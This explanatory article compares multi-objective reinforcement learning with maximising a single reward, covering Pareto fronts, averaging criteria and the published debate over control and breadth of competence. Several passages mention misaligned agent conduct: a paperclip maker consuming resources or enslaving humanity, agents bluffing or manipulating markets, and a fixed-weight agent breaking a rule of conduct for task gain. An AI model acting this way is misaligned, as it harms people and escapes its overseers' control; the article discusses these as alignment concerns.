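# Multi-objective reinforcement learning versus maximising a single reward: control over trade-offs and breadth of competence

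## Rewards, objectives and trade-offs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent normally receives the reward as a single number after every action. A chess program can learn from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a walking robot from a reward in proportion to its forward motion. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) replaces the single number with a list, one entry for each thing the agent's designers or users care about, and keeps the entries separate. Researchers disagree about how much this change affects people's control over an agent and the range of things an agent can learn to do.

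### Learning from a single reward

At each step, an agent such as a parcel-delivery robot in a town receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, which includes its location, its battery charge and the parcels it carries. It then chooses an *action*, such as going straight on, turning or waiting. The state changes, and the agent receives its reward, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for every minute on the road. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one chooses at random according to probabilities.

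What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 8.1 on the third step and about 1.35 on the twentieth. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. Many tasks do end, and each run of such a task from start to finish is called an *episode*. For these tasks, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards without discounting.

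Chance affects most returns, since a road may be blocked or a customer out. The *value function* therefore gives, for each state, the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Most learning methods depend on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Suppose the next step gives the robot a reward of −1 and takes it, with equal chances, to a corner with a value of 10 or a corner with a value of 6. If γ is 0.9, the value of its present position is −1 + 0.9 × 8, or 6.2. The agent can thus correct its estimate after every step, without waiting until the delivery ends.

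Designers usually also assume that the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action (in some versions also on the next state), not on earlier history. A penalty of 5 for bumping into someone is Markov, but a reward of 10 for a delivery if the robot hasn't yet bumped into anyone that day is Markov only when the state includes a record of the day's bumps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give several reasons for studying Markov rewards: they match how economists and biologists treat reward, as the immediate worth of a state of affairs; they are standard in the field; and rewards that depend on whole histories may not be reasonable to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

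A single reward also allows any two policies to be compared, since each has one expected return from the starting point and either one is higher or they tie. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) restates a classical theorem for the standard kind of problem, which has finitely many states and actions and a discounted sum of rewards. Under this theorem, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the agent can't improve on it by choosing actions at random or remembering the past.

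### Several rewards and no best policy

Most practical problems involve more than one concern. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want power, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. The common approach is to combine these into one number, with a reward for power, a penalty for each step of unmet irrigation demand and a large penalty for a flood. The engineers then train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the rewards and penalties until its behaviour is acceptable. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent instead receives a *vector reward*, with separate numbers for power, irrigation and flooding. Its return and value function are also vectors, computed for each objective in the same way as for a single reward.

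Suppose that the delivery robot has two objectives, speed and safety, and that three routes lead to the customer. Route A follows the main road and earns a return of 10 for speed and 0 for safety, written (10, 0). Route B keeps to the footpaths and earns (0, 10). Route C, through the side streets, earns (4, 4). Higher is better on both scales, and the scores cover one whole delivery. (The numbers are a variation on a small example from Roijers and colleagues, in which three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).)

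Route A is the fastest and least safe, B is the safest and slowest, and C falls between them on both objectives. A scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, while C scores 4 on each. No route is at least as good as another on both objectives, so the scores alone don't determine which is best. Each is *Pareto-optimal* among the fixed routes, meaning that no other fixed route improves on it in one objective without doing worse in the other. The set of all Pareto-optimal policies is the *Pareto front*. A fourth route scoring 3 on speed and 4 on safety would not be on the front, because C is faster and just as safe.

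To choose from the front, someone has to supply a *utility function*, a rule that turns the scores on all objectives into one number for ranking outcomes. Reasonable people could give the robot quite different rules. Skalse and Abate (2024) state formally in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a problem with several rewards has no canonical objective to maximise until it comes with a rule for ranking policies.

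- *Linear weighting* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, A scores 7, C scores 4 and B scores 3. Reversing the weights puts B on top (no choice of weights ever puts C first).
- A strict priority for speed, with safety only as a tie-breaker, selects A.
- "The fastest route with a safety score of at least 3" selects C.
- "The worse of the two scores", which Skalse and Abate call MaxMin, gives A and B 0 each and C 4, so it also selects C.

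All these rules assume that gaining on one objective without losing on any other never makes an outcome worse. Roijers and colleagues remark that it is hard to think of a natural rule that violates this assumption. As long as it holds, one can ignore every outcome off the Pareto front without knowing the user's exact preferences.

A person may also decline to rank A against B (incomparability), or may hold that minutes saved and injuries risked have no common unit (incommensurability). A scalar reward cannot represent either position. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who writes a goal as a reward function has already rejected both.

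Agents with vector rewards still use single numbers, because choosing an action with a utility function means comparing one number with another. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish the two approaches by where the objectives are combined. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer combines them beforehand and the agent receives only the result. In MORL, the agent receives the separate rewards and the utility function, and combines the rewards itself. It can then keep what it has learned about speed and about safety when the utility function changes.

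### The average outcome and the outcome of each run

Even a complete utility function leaves a question open when outcomes vary from run to run. One can average the scores over many episodes and then apply the function to the average. This is the *scalarised expected return* (SER). Or one can apply the function to each episode and average the results, which gives the *expected scalarised return* (ESR). With u for the utility function, G for the vector of returns in an episode and E for the average over episodes:

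SER = u(E[G])
ESR = E[u(G)]

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose between A and B, and the utility is the worse of the two scores. Half its deliveries score (10, 0) and half score (0, 10), so the average is (5, 5) and the SER is 5. The ESR is 0 because the worse score in every delivery is 0.

| Policy | Average scores (speed, safety) | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
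| Always B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is better than C under SER but gets the lowest possible score under ESR. With a linear weighting, SER and ESR give the same score, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. At equal weights, the coin toss scores 5 under both.

The appropriate criterion depends on who is affected by the results. A courier firm that sends out thousands of robots a week, and looks only at its monthly averages, has reason to use SER. A customer with a single parcel cares about that one delivery. Hayes and colleagues draw the same contrast with a commuter. SER fits if the employer is flexible, because an early arrival on Tuesday can offset a late one on Monday, but ESR fits if the employer fines every late arrival, because each journey then has to succeed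 by itself. Roijers and colleagues imagine a medical policy that gives one patient full relief of symptoms with severe side effects, and the next patient neither relief nor side effects. The averages may look excellent even though both patients have reason to complain.

C was Pareto-optimal among the fixed routes, but it no longer is once random choice is allowed and averages are what count, because the coin toss's average of (5, 5) beats C's (4, 4) on both objectives. A robot that makes repeated deliveries can also beat C without randomness, by alternating between A and B, starting with A. In their version of the example, Roijers and colleagues show that alternating beats the compromise on both objectives whenever γ exceeds 0.5. With the robot's scores, and discounting from one delivery to the next, the threshold is two thirds. Below it, B's safety score is discounted too heavily to make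 up for the zero from the first delivery.

Now suppose an episode is a day with two deliveries, and the day is judged by the worse of its two totals. A robot that took A in the morning should take B in the afternoon, for a total of (10, 10). One that took C in the morning should take C again, for (8, 8), since either of the other routes would leave one total at 4. The right choice in the afternoon depends on the morning, even though the streets, the battery and the parcel are the same, so the agent must include its running totals in the state. Hayes and colleagues point out that this breaks the ordinary Bellman equation under ESR, because a non-linear utility of the whole day does not split into a part for the rewards already received and a part for those to come.

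One can also apply the utility function to each delivery separately and add up the results. Two trips along C then earn 4 + 4 = 8, while A followed by B earns 0 + 0 = 0, although the day's totals favoured A followed by B. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) present this as a third criterion alongside SER and ESR in *It's a matter of timescale*. It suits harms that happen in an instant. Many light bumps in a car do not add up to the harm of one violent crash, so one has to apply the utility function to the force of each impact before adding the results.

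Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can call for all three timescales at once, and give the example of a workplace with toxic substances. Three employees of differing skill share three tasks over a 30-day month. Harm to a worker rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day, and a second kind of harm rises around 400 units in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled employee takes in about 17.5 units a day, which is acceptable on any given day but comes to 525 over the month. The other two would take in about 28 and 56 units a day on that task, both above the daily threshold. Scheduling based only on daily harm keeps the skilled employee there permanently, while considering monthly harm gives a reason to rotate. Mertens and colleagues report that the criteria lead to different policies in this problem, and they see the lack of methods that combine them as a gap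 in the field.

### What the parties disagree about

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that pursuing reward, which they treat as a single number, is enough for an agent to develop intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents must balance conflicting objectives and adapt when priorities change, and that vector rewards are better for both. They also argue that building general AI on a scalar reward would be unacceptably risky.

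Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this as related to, but distinct from, the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*. Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express, while the newer one is about which abilities pursuing a reward can produce, so someone could accept either and reject the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

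The words "control" and "breadth" cause similar trouble, since each covers several things that need not go together.

Control can mean *steerability*, which is how reliably behaviour follows a stated preference between objectives. If the robot has a dial that runs from speed to safety, and turning it moves the robot from A to B, the robot is steerable. Control can also mean *correctability*, which is how easily overseers can see and change what a deployed agent pursues. Suppose the safety score counts near misses with cars but leaves out cyclists. The dial may work perfectly, but the robot will still endanger cyclists at every setting. Overseers then need a way to notice the omission and repair the objective. Hayes and colleagues describe such a repair in a traffic-control system that treats pollution as one objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers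 split the objective into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. Designers can also correct a single-reward agent by rewriting the reward and retraining the agent, but there the argument is over how soon they would notice the fault and how much work the repair would take.

Breadth has at least three meanings. An agent may cope with *new goals* in a familiar place, such as when the town council decides that safety now matters more than speed. It may cope with *new environments*, such as another town with the same goals. Or it may have a wide *range of abilities*, such as perception, language, social intelligence and the others that Silver and colleagues set out to explain. A robot that has practised every balance of speed and safety in one town can switch between them immediately but may still get lost in the next town. If it has instead pursued only speed in a hundred towns,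 it may be able to find its way anywhere, read signs and get past crowds without having learned how to be careful.

The two camps tend to mean different things by generalisation. Silver and colleagues define it as an agent's ability to handle unfamiliar situations within one complex environment while its reward stays the same. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues grant that a scalar reward can yield some generalisation across states, but focus on what happens when the reward changes. They argue that an agent that has only observed the old reward has no basis for adapting to the new one.

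## The case for maximising a single reward

The case for a single reward rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about goals, and on the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which he later proposed with Silver, Singh and Precup. The second hypothesis holds that an agent pursuing any one of many rewards in a rich enough world will come to show most of the abilities we associate with intelligence.

Two of the four have since founded companies based on this approach. When Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that people often considered him one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents. By September his startup had a valuation of $5 billion and was pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to start his own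 laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he described the aim as a single design that would produce many minds, each learning from its own experience.

### One number for any goal

Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is no sense of better or worse without a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the agent can test its guesses, and anything people have taught it, against the results of its actions. Sutton complains that large language models get no such test from imitating text.

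The reward hypothesis extends this thinking to every goal. Abel and colleagues credit it to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. Silver and colleagues list things that one number can represent, including trade-offs between short-term and long-term outcomes and attitudes to risk. The number can also come from a person, through a thumbs-up, a survey or a spoken remark, so a reward can capture a goal that the person recognises but can't define. For example, a delivery robot could learn from customers' star ratings even if nobody has written down what makes a good delivery.

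The reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain requirements, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* sets out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that the field usually leaves implicit.

### From one goal to many abilities

Silver and colleagues distinguish their reward-is-enough hypothesis from the much weaker claim that designers can in principle train almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a reward each time the agent identifies an object correctly. Their hypothesis is that the agent would learn to identify objects without any reward for doing so, because it needs that ability to get reward for something else.

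The main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to be less hungry. To succeed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence, because other squirrels steal, and it does better if it can bluff about where its nuts are. The other example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. It must recognise dirty utensils through clutter, glare and encrusted food. It can clean more effectively if it understands conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and more effectively still if it can persuade young children to make less mess.

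If no behaviour can earn the maximum reward without memory, then any behaviour that earns it shows memory. This is close to being true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the world is complicated enough to require such abilities. A squirrel in a bare cage with a food dispenser could keep its hunger at zero without planning or bluffing. Silver and colleagues therefore make their claim about environments comparable in complexity to the natural world.

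"Reward is enough" uses the same reasoning to explain why a reward-maximising agent would have to learn rather than start with all the knowledge it needs. A person may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, and build with ice or mud. No agent can store the knowledge needed for all these possible lives, so each has to learn what its own life requires. Other people and animals are part of the environment, and an agent that can anticipate them will usually earn more reward. It may do better than the equilibrium strategies of game theory, because it can exploit the mistakes its opponents actually make.

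Silver and colleagues also think that a single goal explains abilities better than a separate goal for each. A researcher who treats vision as a problem of labelling pictures can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs. The single goal also explains why the animal needs to tell them apart, which is to avoid being eaten. It also accounts for how abilities work together. An agent with separate objectives for vision, language and movement still needs something to coordinate them, whereas the squirrel's abilities all serve the goal of getting food.

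The best evidence for this part of the argument is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had found the pieces very hard to combine. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences, learned how battles in different parts of the board affect one another, and played safe when ahead. It also learned to balance influence against territory, which nobody had managed to formalise satisfactorily. The same method produced a different set of skills in chess. Sutton, a chess player, told Patel he was impressed that the program would sacrifice pieces for a better position and then wait patiently for the benefit.

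AlphaZero shows that one very sparse reward can produce many skills and integrate them. But winning is all that matters in Go, so the example doesn't show how such an agent would cope if its designers also cared about something else. It also doesn't show one agent mastering several games. Patel relayed Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was a method for training a separate specialist for each game. Sutton replied that its designers hadn't tried to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in a single world, and that chess and Atari games are different states within it. He then conceded that no current method is good at generalising from one state to another. This matters because an agent in one rich world would have to generalise in this way to become broadly able.

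### Does it matter which reward?

Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". Their squirrel might seek to live as long as possible, avoid pain or have as many young as it can, and their robot might maximise its owner's healthy eating instead of cleanliness. In every case the agent would still have to see, move about and handle objects. Silver and colleagues extend the point even to an agent that collects round pebbles. Sutton began his answer with "The reward function is arbitrary" when Patel asked him what reward a general agent should have.

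If this is right, researchers who want intelligence don't need to spend years crafting the perfect reward. But even if different rewards produce the same abilities, they can lead agents to use those abilities differently, and most of the dispute over control is about how agents use them. A squirrel that avoids pain and one that maximises its offspring might have equally good eyesight and memory, yet the first would stay out of fights that the second would pick.

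In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson objected that an agent needs an internal model of the world and that *Reward is enough* said little about how to build one. Sutton agreed that an agent needs a model, but said the paper was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." A well-chosen problem forces the agent to build a model, because it can't earn much reward without one. Hanson also thought the view resembled behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and response. Sutton answered that reinforcement learning studies what goes on inside the mind. He accepted that calling people reward maximisers is reductive, but said it was no more demeaning than calling them arrangements of atoms.

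Sutton told Patel that agents learn from everything they sense, in response to another worry, that one number per step is too little to learn from. An agent can improve its predictions of what its actions will do whether or not any reward arrives, and reward is a small though crucial part of what it predicts. The value function also lets an agent learn before the final reward. A chess program may get its +1 only after a hundred moves, but when it captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning goes up, and the increase immediately reinforces the move.

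Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience this would take. They conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will develop general intelligence in practice, but accept that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments. They also acknowledge that their examples from Go, Atari games and robotic gripping are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

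### Several objectives inside one reward

People who care about several things can still use a single reward. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". The delivery robot's designer, for example, can weight speed by 0.7 and safety by 0.3 at every step and send the robot only the sum. Because the weighting is linear, a robot that maximises the total of these rewards also maximises the weighted sum of its speed and safety returns. Sutton's own account of reward also has several parts. He told Patel that an animal's reward is to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and that he would add a component for a growing understanding of its environment.

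Silver and colleagues therefore class multi-objective learning as a special case, along with methods for handling risk. They argue that solutions to specialised problems usually don't generalise, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that Sutton had earlier been blunter, telling them after their 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

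They don't record his reasons. One charitable reading is that an agent has to act, every action strikes some balance between the objectives, and the problem is not well defined until somebody has said which balance is wanted. Skalse and Abate, who do not advocate scalar reward, also treat the problem as incomplete without a ranking rule.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reverse the argument about special cases. A list of rewards may have just one entry, so the scalar problem is a special case of the vector problem, and a method built for vector rewards can handle scalar rewards but not the reverse. Which problem is more general depends on whether someone can fix the trade-off between rewards in advance and leave it unchanged. Silver and colleagues have in mind problems in which the trade-off is already part of the task, so a general method for scalar rewards is enough. Their critics have in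 mind an agent that may have to learn before anyone has settled the trade-off, or keep working after it changes.

### A reward that the user can change

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, addressed this difficulty four years later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They acknowledge that the broadest AI systems at the time had learned mainly from human data. Agents that taught themselves in simulators had beaten champions at several games but had not carried that success over to the real world, where problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem ill-defined. But they argue that imitation can't take an agent beyond what people already know, so they want agents to learn from their own experience again, this time in the real world.

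Such agents would need what Silver and Sutton call *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an action. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, whereas an expert who scores the recipe is prejudging the result. Heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels can also provide grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton still think that one such signal, pursued well enough, might produce broad intelligence. But they concede that pursuing a single signal doesn't appear to give users an AI they can reliably steer towards whatever they want.

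Their answer is to let the reward depend on the user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them get fitter. A neural network takes in the assistant's exchanges with the user and the environment and computes one number from them, perhaps based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The assistant learns by trial and error to maximise that number. If the user asks for help with Spanish instead, the network might base the number on exam results.

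The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. If the network gave too much weight to steps, the user might get sore knees and too little sleep, and would complain. The network would then learn to give sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels: the agent's behaviour maximises the combined signal, while changes to the network are meant to increase the user's satisfaction. In this way, a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of independent learning.

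They present it as a safety benefit too. An agent told to make paperclips need not keep going until it uses up the Earth's resources, because signs of human concern could change its reward well before then. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect agents that act alone for long periods to give people fewer chances to intervene. Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan does not solve the hard part of alignment.

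This comes close to what advocates of vector rewards want. Heart rate, sleep and steps are effectively a vector reward, and the network acts as a utility function. It can combine the signals non-linearly and change the combination when the user's priorities change. Silver and Sutton can still call it a single-reward design because the learning agent receives one number. They add in a footnote that the user's feedback can be treated as the single overall reward, with the network's output as an internal reward that serves it.

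The difference shows when the trade-off changes. The delivery robot's routes score (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (4, 4) for C. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a robot that receives only the combined reward learns that A is worth 7, C 4 and B 3. Customers then complain about near misses, and the network reverses the weights. A robot that has stored the separate scores can immediately recalculate that B is worth 7, C 4 and A 3. The robot that stored only the combined values can't, because its 7 for A could have come from (10, 0), which is now worth 3, or from (7, 7), which would still be worth 7.

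Silver and Sutton's agent might be able to adapt to a revised reward without repeating all its experience, since they also want it to learn a model of the world. Their example is a health assistant that predicts how a recommendation will affect the user's heart rate and sleep. If it could apply the revised reward network to those predictions, it could change its plans. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley allow that a scalar agent might keep its model of how the world changes, but they expect it to need many observations of the new reward before it adapts. This objection is weaker when the agent can consult the network that computes the reward. However, Silver and Sutton don't describe this step explicitly, and it works only because the model tracks the signals separately.

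The two designs also differ in what people can inspect. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues want the agent to learn good policies for many possible trade-offs, so that overseers can review the results and choose another policy if they dislike them. In Silver and Sutton's design, the user reports being more or less satisfied, and the network infers what to change. The weighting of objectives is inside the network, and the user may never see it.

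Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward could in theory develop separate internal rewards, much as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals that feel both hunger and thirst. They think it is more practical for designers to build in separate rewards from the start than to leave the agent to discover them. Silver and Sutton would instead have the agent learn which signals to use and how to combine them.

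## The case for keeping rewards separate

In July 2022 Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia and eleven co-authors published the journal version of *Scalar reward is not enough*. They object to reducing the reward to a single number before the agent receives it, though they don't dispute that maximising reward can produce intelligence. They argue that a single reward prevents an agent from doing some things and makes others harder.

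### Serving any utility function

Vamplew and colleagues claim that an agent with vector rewards can directly optimise any utility function its users choose. A weighted sum doesn't allow this. In the delivery example, no choice of weights ranks route C, the compromise, first. They add that a single number can't always represent a strict priority, such as choosing the safest route and using speed only to break ties. An agent that receives both scores can follow that rule.

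A non-linear formula could replace the weighted sum and still produce a single reward, but it is awkward to use. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain why with the example of an agent that must do as well as possible on one objective while reaching a threshold on another. Suppose the robot has to finish its round quickly with a safety total of at least 3. The designer can't calculate the reward at each step, because the robot may reach 3 and then lose points in a near miss. So the designer has to track the totals outside the agent, give it a reward of 0 until the round ends, and only then supply the combined score. The robot learns slowly because it gets no feedback during the round.

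When outcomes are uncertain, the robot also needs its running totals to choose well. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that if the designer is going to provide those totals anyway, it makes sense for the robot to learn from them directly. Combining the rewards beforehand also commits the designer to judging each episode separately (ESR), even when users care about averages over many episodes (SER).

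Vector agents share some of these difficulties, since they too may need running totals when the utility function is non-linear. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states one consequence in its title. If a robot's next move depends on the safety points it has earned so far, something has to keep counting them after training ends.

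Separate rewards also help little if the agent combines them with fixed weights. With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety, a gain of 5 points in speed outweighs a loss of 10 in safety, whether the designer or the agent combines the scores. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse a model in which an agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the weights are fixed and the task has any positive weight, the agent is almost certain to break the rule when the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. They conclude that adding objectives doesn't by itself settle how an agent should resolve conflicts between them.

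### Preparing for other preferences

In off-policy learning, an agent learns about one policy while following another. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with vector rewards can therefore learn what would be best under other goals while pursuing its present one. It can even learn about objectives that its utility function currently ignores. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley think this ability is essential for advanced AI because people's values can change quickly, as they have on climate change, animal rights and public health.

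The main example used to argue for separate rewards is a self-driving car whose designers have carefully combined travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one reward. If fuel then becomes much more expensive, the designers have to rewrite the reward and the car has to learn a new policy. A car with separate rewards could have learned good policies for many different weightings in advance, so its operators would only need to increase the weight on fuel.

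How much this counts against scalar rewards depends on how the designers wrote the reward. Suppose the reward is the money a trip earns minus what the trip costs, and the car can observe the price of fuel. A price rise then changes the car's situation but not its goal, and a car that had practised at many prices might adapt without a new reward. The example counts against scalar rewards because the designers built the old price into a weighting that the car can't see. Other changes are harder to handle by letting the car observe a price. If passengers start to care more about comfort, for instance, there may be no market price for it.

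An agent trained on separate rewards can prepare only for new trade-offs among the things those rewards measure, which doesn't help if the safety reward leaves out cyclists.

### Separating the reward from its use

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) build a general framework on the claim that scalar problems are a special case of vector problems. In this framework, ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward and a utility function that leaves the return unchanged. They also show that a separate utility function can be useful even with only one reward.

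One example is a mining company that can carry on as usual or commit its workforce to exploratory digging, which might find a lot of ore but might also leave the company unable to fulfil its contracts. The agent's only reward is the quantity of ore. The utility function converts this into money and, if the company breaks its contracts, subtracts a contractual penalty and an estimate of the damage to its reputation.

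Suppose normal work yields ore worth 100. Exploration yields ore worth 200 half the time. The other half, it yields ore worth 40, and the company pays a penalty of 20 and suffers harm to its reputation, valued at h. Exploration is then worth 110 − h/2 on average, so it is better than normal work only if h is below 20. The managers may not know what value to put on h, but if the agent has learned a good policy for each of many values, they can see what each policy does and choose one. They need to decide only whether they value avoiding the harm at more than 20.

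The same applies to the discount factor, γ, which designers normally fix before training. Suppose an agent can collect a gold nugget worth 5 on its second step or one worth 10 on its eighth. With γ at 0.9, the later nugget is worth slightly more, at 4.8 against 4.5. With γ at 0.8, the earlier one is worth almost twice as much, at 4.0 against 2.1. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues propose learning policies for a range of discount factors and letting the user choose among them.

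These examples support the claim that users should be able to change how an agent judges its results. They also show that a single reward can provide some of the flexibility Vamplew and colleagues want, as long as the utility function stays separate from it.

### Specifying and explaining trade-offs

Vamplew and colleagues contend that specifying several rewards is usually easier than designing one that covers everything. The designers of a self-driving car want it to save time and energy and to avoid harming its passengers, other people, animals and property. Engineers can work out how to measure these things, but most are not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. With separate rewards, they can let somebody else decide how to balance the goals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add that several independently designed rewards could reduce the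 risk of a mistake in any one of them. In their work on avoiding side effects, they found that on some problems a single-objective agent took much more time and effort to tune for safe behaviour than a multi-objective one.

Someone still has to define each reward. According to *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning a separate reward for each objective from people's feedback, research on vector rewards largely assumes that the correct vector is already available. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who advocate the multi-objective approach, point out in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that designers have to put the objectives on suitable scales, or one will dominate the rest. They add that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so an agent with many of them may be no easier to predict.

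Vamplew and colleagues also expect separate rewards to produce better explanations. An agent with a single reward can report what situation it perceived and that its action had the highest value. An agent with separate values can say that it went left because doing so took only a few seconds longer and halved the risk of hitting somebody. It can also report what it would have done under a different balance, which would help its overseers tell a bad trade-off from a bad prediction. The explanation would still depend on the agent's estimates, so if the agent misjudged the risk of a collision, its explanation would be misleading too.

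They suggest that an agent could recognise when it doesn't know which trade-off people would want. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. The AI running the factory has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production, so it tries to reach a responsible person and, if it can't, shuts down safely. If the parrot is flying straight at the production line and there is no time for either, the system has to act immediately and report its decision, so that people can review it and adjust the trade-off if they disagree.

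### Which abilities need several rewards?

*Reward is enough* lists abilities that could arise from maximising a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues agree about two of them, "knowledge and learning" and "imitation". They think vector rewards might help an agent acquire these two more efficiently but are not strictly necessary.

The two sides disagree about perception, though both accept that gathering information uses resources. Silver and colleagues give the example of an animal that spends time and energy turning its head to check for a predator. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the right balance between accuracy and the resources used can change over an animal's life. A young animal with sharp eyes may do well to study a threat before deciding whether to fight or flee, while an old one may do better to flee at once. They argue that an agent with separate rewards for time and accuracy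 could adapt more easily. But in this example, saving time and seeing accurately both serve survival. An agent rewarded only for surviving could learn the best balance for each level of eyesight, as long as it could tell how well it was seeing.

Vamplew and colleagues think it is more natural to see *social intelligence* as a problem with several objectives than to treat other agents as part of the environment, because partners with different needs have to find a compromise that all of them will keep to. They cite results from game theory. A standard game in which each player has a single payoff always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, but there may be none when payoffs are vectors, even if all the players know how the others value each outcome. These results show that the two kinds of game differ mathematically. They don't show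 that an agent with a single reward can't learn to handle other people, and Silver and colleagues don't rely on equilibria.

The two sides also differ over which social skills are desirable. Silver and colleagues count bluffing as part of social intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues say that an agent trading locally generated electricity on behalf of a household should not manipulate the market or submit bluff bids, even if doing so would earn the most reward.

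On *language*, they accept that a scalar reward is enough for agents to develop and use it. They doubt that it can account for all the ways people use language, such as trying to persuade someone without losing that person's trust. Silver and colleagues expect an agent to build long-term relationships if these help it negotiate for food, so on their account it would protect trust because trust is useful later. This explanation is less convincing when a person is honest with a stranger to their own disadvantage and expects nothing in return. One could add honesty to the reward, but the reward would then combine several concerns.

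The two sides largely mean different things by *generalisation*. Vamplew and colleagues' objection concerns only new tasks and new preferences, as in the fuel example.

The last ability is *general intelligence*, and here Vamplew and colleagues question whether anyone should want a single reward to produce it. They compare the pebble-collecting agent to the superintelligent paperclip maker that enslaves humanity in a well-known thought experiment. They argue that even if one reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it is not enough to produce general intelligence that is aligned with human interests.

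### Hunger, thirst and dopamine

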